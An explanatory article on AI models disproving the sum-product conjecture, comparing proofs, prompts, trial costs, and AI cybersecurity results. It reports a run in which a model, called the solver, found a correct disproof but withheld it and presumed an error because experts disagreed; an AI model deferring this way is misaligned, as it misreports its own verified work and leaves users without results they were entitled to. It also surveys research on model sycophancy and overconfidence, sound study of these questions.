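Claude's treatment of collisions is simpler in one respect, because the proof never has to establish a minimum distance between units. Bloom and colleagues use their golden-ratio lemma twice, to exclude collisions and to bound |GG|. Claude's remainder argument needs only an upper limit on the ratios of units in G, and the covering argument works for any lattice.

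However, Claude's proof relies on a deeper result for the regulator, Louboutin's theorem, which is a precise estimate from analytic number theory. Bloom and colleagues obtain R ≤ Δ in a few lines from a textbook inequality. Claude could have used their bound, but ε would have been smaller.

Claude's saving is larger despite the worse tower, and the calculation used earlier for the human constant explains why. If the bound on |AA|/|A|² is (L/Y)^d, the best possible c is about 1/(eL). The human estimates give L ≈ 419,531. Claude's give L ≈ 5 · 984 ≈ 4,900, chiefly because the covering argument compares GG with G directly. The remainder condition then divides the result by 3:

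| Estimates | L | Best c, approximately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bloom and colleagues | 419,531 | 0.0000009 |
| Claude, with the best Θ | 4,900 | 0.000025 |
| Claude, in fields with root discriminant 857.57 | 670 | 0.00018 |
| The same, with the human choice of P | 670 | 0.00055 |
| Althoefer | 515 | 0.0007 |

Claude predicts in a closing remark of its paper that better towers and tighter counting would improve ε "by several orders of magnitude". A better tower alone improves it by about one order of magnitude. The October record of Zhang and colleagues is more than three orders of magnitude above Claude's value, but they had to change the construction to reach it.

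The human paper also proves much more than Claude's, which has nothing about sums and products of more than two elements, remainders modulo a prime, function fields or equations in units. Claude's paper also omits the human paper's corollary about sets with a very small sum set, although this follows directly from Claude's lemmas with a larger S. Claude's unit-distance paper similarly omitted a stronger theorem that its lemmas imply.

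The eight primes from 3 to 23 also appear in the human paper, in a lemma about fields where a chosen prime splits completely. This overlap could make a reader suspect copying, but Claude had already used these primes in the unit-distance paper. The human lemma also uses them differently, allowing ramification at those primes throughout the extension and bounding the root discriminant by their full product, about 111.5 million.

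### Who has checked it

The proof is correct. It cites classical theorems, and every other step is a short calculation that a reader can repeat. Some of the commentary is less careful. One remark is headed "Where the approximate subring lives", but an approximate subring would have both few sums and few products, close to |A| of each. Solymosi's inequality rules this out for real numbers, and the sets in the paper are far from satisfying both conditions.

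Before publication, Claude did the checking itself, in the loop of drafts and referee reports that Alpöge described. Huang, the outsider who has most visibly studied the paper, treats it as a valid proof. Huang also reports verifying "all proofs", but this may refer only to the seven that Huang's own system produced.

There appears to be no Lean version of Claude's paper. The human proof has one, which originally assumed a single classical theorem without proof: the existence of totally real fields of growing degree with bounded root discriminant. Kim Morrison submitted this theorem as a Lean benchmark problem, *Martinet's asymptotically-good totally real towers*, which nobody had solved in June 2026.

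According to Lean's leaderboard, Axiom Prover, a system from the company Axiom Math, had done so by November. The problem has the same statement as the assumption in the human proof's formalization, so together the two Lean proofs establish that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers, although nobody seems to have published them as a single file. Axiom Prover also proved the n^(1+δ) form of the unit-distance disproof.

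Much of this would carry over to Claude's argument. Martinet's fields and the inequality R ≤ Δ are already in Lean, so the remaining work is mostly the remainder argument and the covering argument, both elementary. Formalizing them would confirm Claude's method with some unspecified c > 0.

Confirming the value 0.00001 would take more work, because it depends on Louboutin's bound and on the specific tower over √111,546,435. Axiom Prover has also solved the Lean problem *Shafarevich's relation-rank bound*, which covers part of what the tower requires. But the Lean statement applies only to extensions whose degree is a power of an odd prime, and the degrees in Claude's tower are powers of 2.

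## A run that found a disproof and declined to assert it

Besides the finished proof, Alpöge linked a document that Claude Opus 4.8 had written about another attempt at the problem. *An unconditional chain, not asserted* describes how a model, called only "the solver", constructed a counterexample to the conjecture over the real numbers. The argument was correct, but the solver refused to claim the result because a disproof that contradicts the experts was "far more likely to indicate an undetected error than to be true".

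No source names the solver's model. Opus 4.8 wrote that one label in the argument was the solver's own marking, "not ours", so it was commenting on another run's work, although that run could also have used Opus. The solver was most likely a Mythos model, but this is a guess based on The Decoder's report that in the unit-distance test, Mythos solved the problem and Opus 4.7 wrote it up. Opus 4.8 reorganized the mathematics but quoted word for word the reasons for withholding the result.

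### Orbits that cannot overlap

The solver used the familiar ingredients: a totally real field of large degree d, a box G of units with absolute values between 1/C and C in every embedding, and a collection of algebraic integers. It multiplied an algebraic integer x by every unit in G and called the result the orbit of x. The set A is a union of such orbits, and two orbits collide when they overlap.

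Bloom and colleagues prevented collisions by taking the integers from a narrow range, and Claude's published proof did so with a condition on remainders. The solver selected the integers one at a time:

1. List all nonzero algebraic integers whose absolute value is at most R/C in every embedding, for some large R.
2. Choose any number x₁ from the list, and cross out every number that equals x₁ times a unit from the larger box with C² in place of C.
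3. Choose x₂ from what remains, cross out its multiples in the same way, and continue until the list is empty.

If ux₁ = u′x₂ for two units u and u′ in G, then x₂/x₁ = u/u′ is a unit from the larger box, so step 2 would have crossed out x₂. The same reasoning applies to any two chosen numbers, so the orbits never overlap.

In the field of √2 with C = 3 and R = 9, the list has 14 numbers. Choosing 1 crosses out −1 and the four numbers ±1 ± √2, which are all units. Choosing √2, 2, 2√2 and 3 uses up the rest. G has six elements, so A has 30. The five chosen numbers have 15 pairwise products (counting squares), and the larger box has ten units, so there are at most 150 products of elements of A, compared with 465 if every pair gave a different product.

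In general, each choice crosses out at most 5^(d−1) · |G| numbers, by the covering argument that also appears in Althoefer's note and in Claude's published proof. The number of orbits is therefore at least the length of the list divided by 5^(d−1) · |G|. Each orbit has |G| elements, so |G| cancels, and A has at least about

(R/(5C√r))^d

elements, where r is the root discriminant. The greedy selection costs a factor of 5 per unit of degree. In return, the solver didn't need to show that units are far apart or impose any condition on remainders.

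Every product of two elements of A is a unit from the larger box times a product of two chosen numbers. Counting these products shows that |AA|/|A|² is at most about 5^d/|G|. The construction therefore works if G has at least (5 + ε)^d elements for some fixed ε > 0 and R is large enough to limit the number of sums.

### Two repairs and one unverified link

The solver then commissioned an independent attempt to break the argument. The verifier, as the document calls whatever carried this out, found two defects.

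The first was in the choice of R. Every sum of two elements of A lies in a box of size 2R, so there are at most about (4R)^d sums. Dividing by |A|² gives (100C²r/R)^d. The solver originally set R = 100C²r, which makes the bracketed expression equal to 1, so the bound gives no power saving in any degree. Setting R to at least 1,000C²r reduces the bound by a factor of at least ten for each unit of degree. R is a free parameter, so nothing else has to change.

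The second defect was the false assumption that a field with many small units has a bounded root discriminant. Adjoining the square root of a huge prime to a field with very many small units doubles the degree and keeps all those units, but it can make the root discriminant as large as you like. R is a multiple of r, so an unbounded r would let the elements of A grow and would eliminate the power saving. The solver had to require both many small units and a bounded root discriminant.

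At this point the solver claimed only a conditional theorem, that the sum-product conjecture is false if there are totally real fields of unbounded degree with bounded root discriminant and at least (5 + ε)^d units in G. It listed the existence of such fields as an open question. The class field towers supply totally real fields of unbounded degree with bounded root discriminant, but these fields have enough small units only if their regulators grow at most exponentially in d, and the solver thought the known bounds were too weak to show this.

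The verifier disagreed. The regulator bound depends on the residue κ from the class number formula. For abelian fields of degree d, κ is a product of d − 1 factors, each at most about the logarithm of its conductor, a whole number. The solver had in effect allowed every factor to be as large as log Δ, the logarithm of the discriminant. But the product of the conductors is Δ, so their logarithms add up to log Δ. The product of these logarithms is largest when they are all equal, so log Δ can be replaced by log Δ/(d − 1) in the bound for each factor. At the solver's root discriminant of 913, log Δ is about 6,800 at degree 1,000 and keeps growing with the degree, while log Δ/(d − 1) stays at about 6.8. Louboutin's theorem gives a bound of the same shape for non-abelian fields.

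So the hypothesis already followed from known theorems, which put the regulator below about e^(6d), and a box with log C ≈ 2,000 then contains enough units. The solver included this argument in its final report and labelled it "unverified chain". Claude's published proof, *A counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^{2−ε} sum–product bound over R*, uses the same residue bound, one of the inputs described in its abstract as "classical and unconditional".

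The withheld disproof also gave a larger saving, which the verifier estimated at about 0.00002, twice the published value. With Louboutin's bound and the best choice of C, the greedy construction gives about 0.0005.

### No error found, but an error presumed

After the two repairs, the verifier re-derived every step and found no further errors. It also looked for known theorems that the construction might contradict and found none. Rainer Zimmert's lower bound, for example, shows that regulators grow at least like e^(0.46d), which is compatible with an upper bound of e^(6d). The theorem of Evertse, Schlickewei and Schmidt on equations in units gives bounds exponential in the number of independent units. That number is proportional to log |A| here, so the theorem does not rule out the construction.

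These checks should have raised the verifier's confidence. But when the hypothesis turned out to be a known fact, the verifier called this "fatal for the narrative, not a victory". A conditional disproof had seemed acceptable because the condition might fail, but an unconditional one contradicted the experts, so the verifier reasoned that "the rational conclusion is that the route contains an as-yet-unlocated error".

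The solver accepted this and named three possible errors: a subtle flaw in the counting, a misquoted or misapplied theorem, and an incompatibility between the constants in the cited results. The third is easy to rule out because, as in the other two proofs, one can fix the constants in order (r, C, then R) before d goes to infinity. The counting takes about a page. That leaves the cited theorems, and the solver first recommended checking the exact statements of the residue bound and the result on towers.

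It also recommended that a number theorist referee a full write-up, and that someone compute examples in fields of moderate degree. The computation would have done little to test the conclusion, because with log C near 2,000 the sets are far too large to list, and in small examples the sum bound is vacuous.

The verifier's new evidence was that it had found no unrepaired error. Its verdict that an error was overwhelmingly likely came from the consensus, which the solver already had. If the solver treated that verdict as a second opinion, it counted the consensus twice.

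### The inference in numbers

Disbelieving an argument in which nobody can find a mistake may still be reasonable. Let p be the probability, before any checking, that the argument is correct. Suppose the checker accepts a correct argument with probability t and a flawed one with probability f. If the checker accepts the argument, Bayes' rule gives

odds that it is correct = p/(1 − p) · t/f.

A strong consensus makes p small. If experts give the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, and a model's purported disproof of a false conjecture is correct one time in five, then p is 1%. The table also shows the result for p = 10%.

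| Correct arguments accepted (t) | Flawed arguments accepted (f) | Probability of correctness if p = 1% | If p = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 83.8% | 33.6% | 2% | 22% |
| 80% | 5% | 14% | 64% |
| 80% | 1% | 45% | 90% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 89% | 99% |

The first row uses measured rates that *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic verifiers, reports for a language model judging solutions to competition problems. With such a checker, "overwhelmingly likely" fairly describes the chance of an error, and withholding is right. With the checker in the second row, one would need a prior below about 0.3% to remain 95% sure of an error.

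Some checkers are better than the first, although their error rates are uncertain. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an agent that examined proofs step by step caught all ten flawed proofs and passed eight of eleven valid ones. Ten flawed proofs are too few to place it in the table, since a checker that accepts a quarter of flawed proofs would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. The sum-product verifier found two real defects, so it at least didn't approve everything automatically.

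Repeating the check helps only if the checkers make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that panels of different models almost never agreed on the same wrong answer in competition mathematics, but did so on 3% of a set of graduate-level science questions. If every available checker accepted the same 3% of flawed proofs, then with p = 1% no number of acceptances could raise the probability above 25%.

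Looking up a theorem is a different kind of check. In the second row with p = 1%, the odds that the argument is correct are 16 to 99. The verifier wrote that everything depended on the residue bound, so suppose that 90 of those 99 parts of doubt concern the cited theorems. Finding the theorems in the literature exactly as quoted would remove those 90 parts, leaving odds of 16 to 9, or 64%. A second, independent reading of the counting, as reliable as the first, would then raise this to 97%.

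The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the difference between two decisions. When the solver stopped, it had good reason not to announce a disproof. It had much less reason to stop there and call an error overwhelmingly likely, since it had already identified the check that would change the odds most. Its restrictions may have prevented it from looking up Louboutin's paper, but a weaker bound is enough, and it could have proved one itself, as Bloom and colleagues did in a few lines.

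The expert consensus was weak evidence against a counterexample built from fields of growing degree, because experts had not tested the conjecture against such fields and were not close to a proof. The best lower bound had barely improved on |A|^(4/3) since 2009.

### Models' confidence in their own proofs

Most of the research on this subject supports caution. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports that the strongest model in BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark of false theorems, "proved" the false statement about 29% of the time. A model that makes this error so often needs some way to question a fluent argument, and checking whether the conclusion is believable is an easy one.

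A more recent test found strong overconfidence about open problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Always answering 50% would have scored better. The ranking was still informative, since a problem the model solved had a higher forecast than one it didn't solve about 71% of the time.

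These were forecasts made before the attempt, not assessments of a finished proof, and the list excluded the most famous problems. Khaitan and colleagues also report that the model often mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. In the sum-product run, the solver made the opposite mistake, treating what amounted to a full proof as a flawed reduction.

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) worked out when deferring to experts improves a model's accuracy. Their models answered yes-or-no questions from a supplied text, then learned that another assistant, described as a specialist, disagreed, but not why. If a model's first answers are correct with frequency a, changing answers raises its accuracy only if it changes wrong ones at more than a/(1 − a) times the rate at which it changes right ones. At 90% accuracy, this ratio is nine. All five models in the main experiment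 fell below their thresholds and lost between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points of accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8, tested on a smaller set of questions, was the only model to exceed its threshold.

The same formula, applied to proofs, gives different results for weak and strong solvers. If only one in five of a model's disproofs is correct, the threshold is 1/4, and even rejecting all of them improves its accuracy. If nine in ten are correct, rejecting disproofs because experts disagree lowers its accuracy unless the model is very selective about which ones it rejects. A habit of deference that suited the models of 2025 can therefore become harmful as models improve.

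Models also seem to defer most when they cannot check for themselves. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), models under pressure from a user gave in on 3.5% of the puzzles they could solve reliably and 35.5% of those they could not. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 raised its share of correct first answers from 69.9% to 100%, so it had far less reason to defer. The sum-product solver also deferred on the one step it had not verified, although it then came to doubt the steps it had verified.

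Models can wrongly reject a result for reasons other than deference. In July the blogger minimaxir (2026) showed 14 models the new counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which one can confirm by computing a determinant and evaluating three points. Seven confirmed it and five rejected it. The five that rejected it made wrong claims about the determinant, and the models' reasoning showed little suspicion of the person asking, so poor algebra is the simpler explanation. Opus 4.8 assumed that the counterexample was already known and asked for more information before deciding.

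Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) suggests that Claude's doubts during its work on the Riemann zeta function may have come from its training, where it had learned that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited. Encouragement helped, and a similarly encouraging prompt preceded the Jacobian disproof. Willison reproduces a prompt from the encryption project with the complaint that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try".

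Encouragement can fix this, but it can also lead a model to assert false proofs. It is safest when a checker almost never accepts a flawed proof, because a wrong attempt then wastes only computing time. *h1* (2026) describes such a system, in which a model writes proofs for Lean. Its prompt includes the instruction that whether a problem is open "must not enter your reasoning", and it forbids cheating just as firmly. The sum-product solver had no Lean proof to rely on. Huang removed the doubt more directly for a model working in ordinary prose, using a prompt that presented the disproof as an accepted theorem.

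## GPT-5.5 Pro on the same problem

Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI published a transcript in which GPT-5.5 Pro also disproves the sum-product conjecture over the real numbers. The mathematician Boris Alexeev wrote the prompts. In one of them, he supplied the unit-distance proof and told the model to use the same approach.

Bloom and colleagues started from almost the same place, having also just read the unit-distance proof. But they did not know that its method would work for sums and products, whereas Alexeev assumed this in the prompt. The model still had to find a suitable set and show that it has few sums and few products, neither of which is in that proof. The transcript therefore tests whether GPT-5.5 Pro can apply a method from one problem to another, not whether it would have thought of using fields of growing degree.

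Xiao Ma had already used the same public model to reproduce the unit-distance disproof. According to the essay *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, Ma gave the model no hints beyond saying that a disproof was known and asking it to suggest some profound ideas and then develop one. The essay argues that a company announcing a discovery by a new model should check whether its older models could have made it. Huang ran such a check for the sum-product problem in July.

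### Eight trials

Huang used the version of GPT-5.5 Pro dated 23 April 2026, with tools and web search turned off. Each trial was a single conversation with three prompts:

1. State the theorem, and ask for the most promising approach and a step-by-step plan. The model should prove what it can and judge whether each remaining gap looks closable.
2. Ask for a complete proof, allowing the model to change its approach.
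3. Ask the model to look for errors and gaps in its proof, repair them and write out the final version.

The only mathematics in the prompts is the theorem and a remark that it disproves the conjecture. The rest would work for any other theorem. The setup is much simpler than Alpöge's harness. It has no parallel instances that exchange ideas, and the model reviews its proof in the conversation that produced it.

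Seven of the eight trials ended with a correct proof. In trial 2, the proof was still incomplete after the review, and the model's output identified the gap. With only eight trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 47% to over 99%. Anthropic has not published a comparable success rate for Claude.

Huang also reports how many reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while thinking, each prompt used:

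| Trial | Plan | Proof | Review | Total (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 19.8 | 162.0 |
| 2 (incomplete) | 61.8 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 182.2 |
| 3 | 51.1 | 31.8 | 16.1 | 99.0 |
| 4 | 70.0 | 61.9 | 16.5 | 148.5 |
| 5 | 68.3 | 25.2 | 17.6 | 111.1 |
| 6 | 62.8 | 29.5 | 17.4 | 109.7 |
| 7 | 60.1 | 57.7 | 14.0 | 131.8 |
| 8 | 54.8 | 39.6 | 20.6 | 115.0 |

The trials used an average of 132,400 tokens each. Trial 2 used the most, and about two thirds of its excess over the average came from the review. The model had started that trial with a bad plan, so it was still trying to complete a proof when it should have been checking one. Trial 1 also began with a bad plan, but the model found a workable approach during the second prompt and needed only a normal review.

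The first two token counts would not have predicted which trial would fail. Trial 2 used fewer tokens than trial 1 on both the plan and the proof, and about as many as trial 4 on the proof. Huang concludes that token use shows where a model has difficulty but does not reliably predict success.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro* lists a price of $180 per million output tokens, so the reasoning cost about $24 per trial, or about $27 per correct proof when the failed trial is included. The prompts and visible answers add a little more.

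Huang checked the proofs personally, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro helping to explain them. The code, intermediate outputs and final proofs are public, so anyone can repeat the check or recount the successes. The proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose, not Lean. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) describes a fuller release, that of OpenAI's July proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem from the 1970s. That proof came with both its exact prompt and a Lean formalization.

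Huang doesn't report whether other versions of the prompts did worse. With prompts this general, though, there was little to tune.

### Why the date of the model matters

If a solution is in a model's training data, a correct answer may only show that the model memorized it. This problem is called data contamination, and web search creates a similar one. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, recalls that many of the early "solutions" to Erdős problems were answers that a model had found in the existing literature.

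GPT-5.5 Pro became available through OpenAI's API on 24 April, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), and its stated knowledge cutoff is 1 December 2025. It predates both the human disproof and the unit-distance disproof, so it cannot have learned the idea of growing degree from either. Prior exposure is harder to rule out in Alpöge's test of Claude, where outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the model had access to. The variety of the seven proofs is further evidence against recall, because a model that had memorised one proof would probably have kept producing it.

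This kind of test works only with models released before the human disproof, and researchers can repeat Huang's experiment only while OpenAI offers the April version.

Researchers who want to test newer models need problems without public solutions. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses research questions that its contributors have solved but not published. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported in June that the best AI system scored 6 on the project's second set of ten questions. This score is not comparable to Huang's seven out of eight, because it covers ten different problems and Huang's result comes from repeated attempts at one. Once the solutions are public, a set like this has the same contamination problem.

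Recent conjectures are easier to collect, but some turn out not to be open. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gathered 2,261 conjectures from recent mathematics papers, all labelled open by a small model. A stronger model then rejected 337.

They found another reason to turn off web search. When it was available, the model made a median of 18 search calls per conjecture, and some answers read more like literature reviews than attempts at the problem. Huang turned off search to prevent contamination, but this may also have kept the model working on the mathematics.

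### What the prompt gave away

In the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the conversation, Huang told the model that the theorem "was recently proved" and that mathematicians accept it. Huang then stated in the first prompt that counterexamples exist. So the model had been told which side to argue and had no reason to distrust a proof for contradicting the experts.

Separate runs for a proof and a disproof, as Huang suggests, would hide which direction is correct. They would probably increase token use by a little more than the doubling Huang estimates, because a run in the wrong direction cannot succeed and may use as many tokens as trial 2. A successful run and a run like trial 2 together use about 307,000 tokens, or 2.3 times Huang's average.

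Whether this also deals with doubt depends on the system prompt. If both runs keep the statement that the theorem is proved and accepted, the run asked for a disproof receives exactly the text that Huang used, so its success rate should be the same. But the other run has to prove a false statement that the prompt presents as established, and it may return a convincing false proof, as models did on the BrokenMath benchmark. The user could then have both a proof and a disproof of the same conjecture and, unlike Huang, who already knew which side was right, would need a reliable way to find the error in one of them.

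If both runs instead drop the reassurance, the model no longer has a reason to ignore the experts. It might then find a correct disproof but withhold it, as the solver did in the run Anthropic documented. Huang didn't test this version, so the success rate of seven out of eight applies only when the model is given the reassurance, and the rate without it could be lower.

A prompt can discourage doubt without making a false claim. OpenAI told its model not to dismiss the cycle double cover conjecture as unsolved and to spend at least eight hours on it before giving up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The prompt in *h1* tells the story of George Dantzig, who arrived late to a class, mistook two famous unsolved problems in statistics for homework and solved them, and Huang's system prompt put GPT-5.5 Pro in Dantzig's position.

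Not being told whether to prove or refute a conjecture seems to be less of an obstacle by itself, at least for newer models. Jenne and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol and two stronger models to "prove or refute" 200 randomly chosen conjectures, without indicating which was right. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a review by another instance of the same model. No experts checked them, and some of the counterexamples, such as a graph with a single vertex, exploited careless wording in the conjectures.

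Still, the models often decided that a conjecture was false. These were recent conjectures with little expert opinion behind them, so the result is weaker evidence of how a model would treat its own disproof of a conjecture that experts had believed for fifty years.

### Preventing collisions, or living with them

Huang compares the seven proofs with the human proof, Claude's proof and the one in Alexeev's transcript. All ten use the same kind of number field, and eight of them, including five of Huang's seven, multiply a box G of units by a set P of algebraic integers. These eight differ mainly in how they deal with collisions.

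Proof 5 (the proof from trial 5) does essentially the same as the human paper. Proof 8 has the simplest method: add the same whole number q to every element of P. Suppose two different pairs (u, p) and (u′, p′) then collide:

u(q + p) = u′(q + p′).

If u = u′, then p = p′ and the pairs are the same. Otherwise the only solution is q = (u′p′ − up)/(u − u′), so each possible collision rules out at most one whole number. Since there are finitely many possible collisions, all but finitely many choices of q avoid them all.

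In the field ℚ(√2), suppose the units are 1 and 1 + √2, and P consists of the same two numbers. Two of the four products of a unit and an element of P are equal, because 1 · (1 + √2) = (1 + √2) · 1. Adding 1 to both elements of P changes them to 2 and 2 + √2, and the four products are then all different: 2, 2 + √2, 2 + 2√2 and 4 + 3√2. The only whole-number shifts that leave some products equal are 0 and −1.

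The shift may have to be enormous, which might seem to spoil the count of the sums. But the sum of two elements of the new set is

q(u + u′) + (up + u′p′).

For fixed q, the two expressions in brackets determine the sum. Both lie in boxes whose sizes do not depend on q, so the number of sums is bounded independently of q.

Proof 6 allows collisions. Multiplying P by a single unit gives |P| different elements, so |A| ≥ |P| regardless of collisions. This bound is much weaker than |G| · |P|. With it, the usual estimate for the products, |AA| ≤ |GG| · |P|², is useless because it is never below |P|². Proof 6 therefore bounds the size of the product set with a separate argument.

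### Two proofs without units

Proofs 4 and 7 do not use units at all. They choose a small positive number p and a large number T, and let A consist of all algebraic integers x whose values x₁, …, x_d in the d embeddings satisfy

|x₁|^p + … + |x_d|^p ≤ d · T^p.

This condition limits a kind of average of the values. If p is small, a few very large values hardly raise the average, so the region has long spikes along the coordinate axes. As p approaches zero, the average approaches the geometric mean of the absolute values, which is the d-th root of the norm's absolute value. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so limiting the norm would suit multiplication. But infinitely many algebraic integers can have the same norm, as units can. Keeping p above zero makes A finite and limits its sums.

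Two inclusions make the proof work.

**Sums.** For p ≤ 1, |x + y|^p is at most |x|^p + |y|^p. Adding two elements of A therefore at most doubles the limit on the right-hand side, so the sum lies in the region with T replaced by 2^(1/p) · T.

**Products.** The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ|xᵢyᵢ|^(p/2) ≤ √(Σ|xᵢ|^p · Σ|yᵢ|^p) ≤ d · T^p.

Since T^p = (T²)^(p/2), the product lies in the region with p/2 in place of p and T² in place of T.

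It remains to count the algebraic integers in these regions. Suppose that each count is close to the region's volume divided by √Δ, the volume of a lattice cell. Then T cancels when one compares the products with |A|², and |AA| is smaller than |A|² by a factor of about (k/√r)^d. Here r is the root discriminant and k depends only on p:

| Region | k |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary box | 2 |
| p = 1 | 4 |
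| p = 1/10 | 11.4 |
| p = 1/100 | 35.5 |
| p = 1/200 | 50.2 |

In the fields that Bloom and colleagues use for their numerical estimate, √r is about 29.3, so an ordinary box of algebraic integers doesn't work without units, but p = 1/100 already gives a saving. For small p, k is about 2√(π/p), so whenever the root discriminant is bounded, some p is small enough to work.

The sums are easier. The bound for |A+A| grows like T^d while |A|² grows like T^(2d), so a large enough T makes the sum set small as well. Because p and T stay fixed as d goes to infinity, these savings become a power of |A|.

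Huang notes that these proofs need much less number theory, with no regulators or Dirichlet unit theorem, but that the counting is more technical than for boxes. That counting may be why trials 4 and 7 used about 60,000 tokens each on the second prompt, compared with an average of 32,000 for trials 3, 5, 6 and 8.

The region's spikes make the averaging argument for boxes hard to apply. That argument subtracts one lattice point from the others, and here subtraction can stretch the region by a factor of 2^(1/p), which outweighs the gain from a small p.

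One way around this is to assign each algebraic integer the cell of points closer to it than to any other. A theorem of Wojciech Banaszczyk on lattices implies that the root-mean-square distance per coordinate from an algebraic integer to any point of its cell is at most r/2. If T is large enough, the cells at the edge of the region make little difference, so the count is close enough to the volume. With p = 1/200 and the same fields, this gives a saving c of about 0.00025, which is 25 times the value in Claude's paper.

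## Mark Chen's comparison with finding software vulnerabilities

By June 2026, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had disproved the sum-product conjecture over the real numbers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared proving theorems with finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can exploit. When Anthropic's Mythos came out, Chen had thought that models able to prove 80-year-old theorems could surely find vulnerabilities. He supposed that Anthropic's researchers were now reasoning in reverse, that a model this good at finding vulnerabilities should also be able to prove theorems.

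The 80-year-old theorem must be the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős posed in 1946. The Washington Post covered OpenAI's result under the heading "An 80-year-old puzzle". The sum-product conjecture is only about 50 years old.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks before OpenAI announced the disproof. If Chen remembers the order correctly, people at OpenAI already knew in early April that a model could do this, or at least expected it. This inference from the wording of a casual remark is plausible, because mathematicians had to check the proof before the announcement, but Chen may have merged two events in hindsight.

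### What Mythos Preview found

Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the flaw was found in a set of a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anthropic published the number of attempts for this search, which Alpöge did not do for the sum-product proof.

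An attacker also needs an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. The earlier model Opus 4.6 had turned known Firefox flaws into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment.

Firefox's developers also used an early version of Mythos Preview to look for new flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had identified, compared with 22 that Opus 4.6 had helped to find for Firefox 148. Mozilla doesn't say how much effort went into each search, so the twelvefold difference doesn't measure how much better the newer model is. Mozilla judged that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the flaws. Melanie Matchett Wood similarly thought that a suitable group of experts could have found the unit-distance counterexample.

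The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

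*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version did better a month later, completing the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. In February, the institute had estimated that AI's security capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (The Decoder) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend.

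Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for a public release and restricted it to roughly 50 organizations. These organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical software, used it to find flaws in their own products under Project Glasswing. Anthropic says that the model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities "entirely autonomously", but people still chose the targets, as they did in the sum-product test.

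The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, and puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

Epoch AI is less sure about Mythos Preview's lead in finding software vulnerabilities, the ability Chen mentioned. In April, 21 organizations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average, and in May they disclosed 262% more. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview on code that other AI tools had already scanned,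 it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

### OpenAI's security results

OpenAI's security models of 2026 were versions of its general models, with extra training and fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June, compares GPT-5.5 with its security version:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws | 81.8% | 85.6% |
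| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in complex software and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |

By then GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's code-scanning tool had helped people find flaws in Firefox, Safari, OpenBSD and FreeBSD. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported flaws found with GPT-5.6-Cyber, including two previously unknown ones in Chrome's JavaScript engine, at least five in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database and over 400 in the kernel of a popular operating system. OpenAI rated the model "High" for security capability, one level below "Critical".

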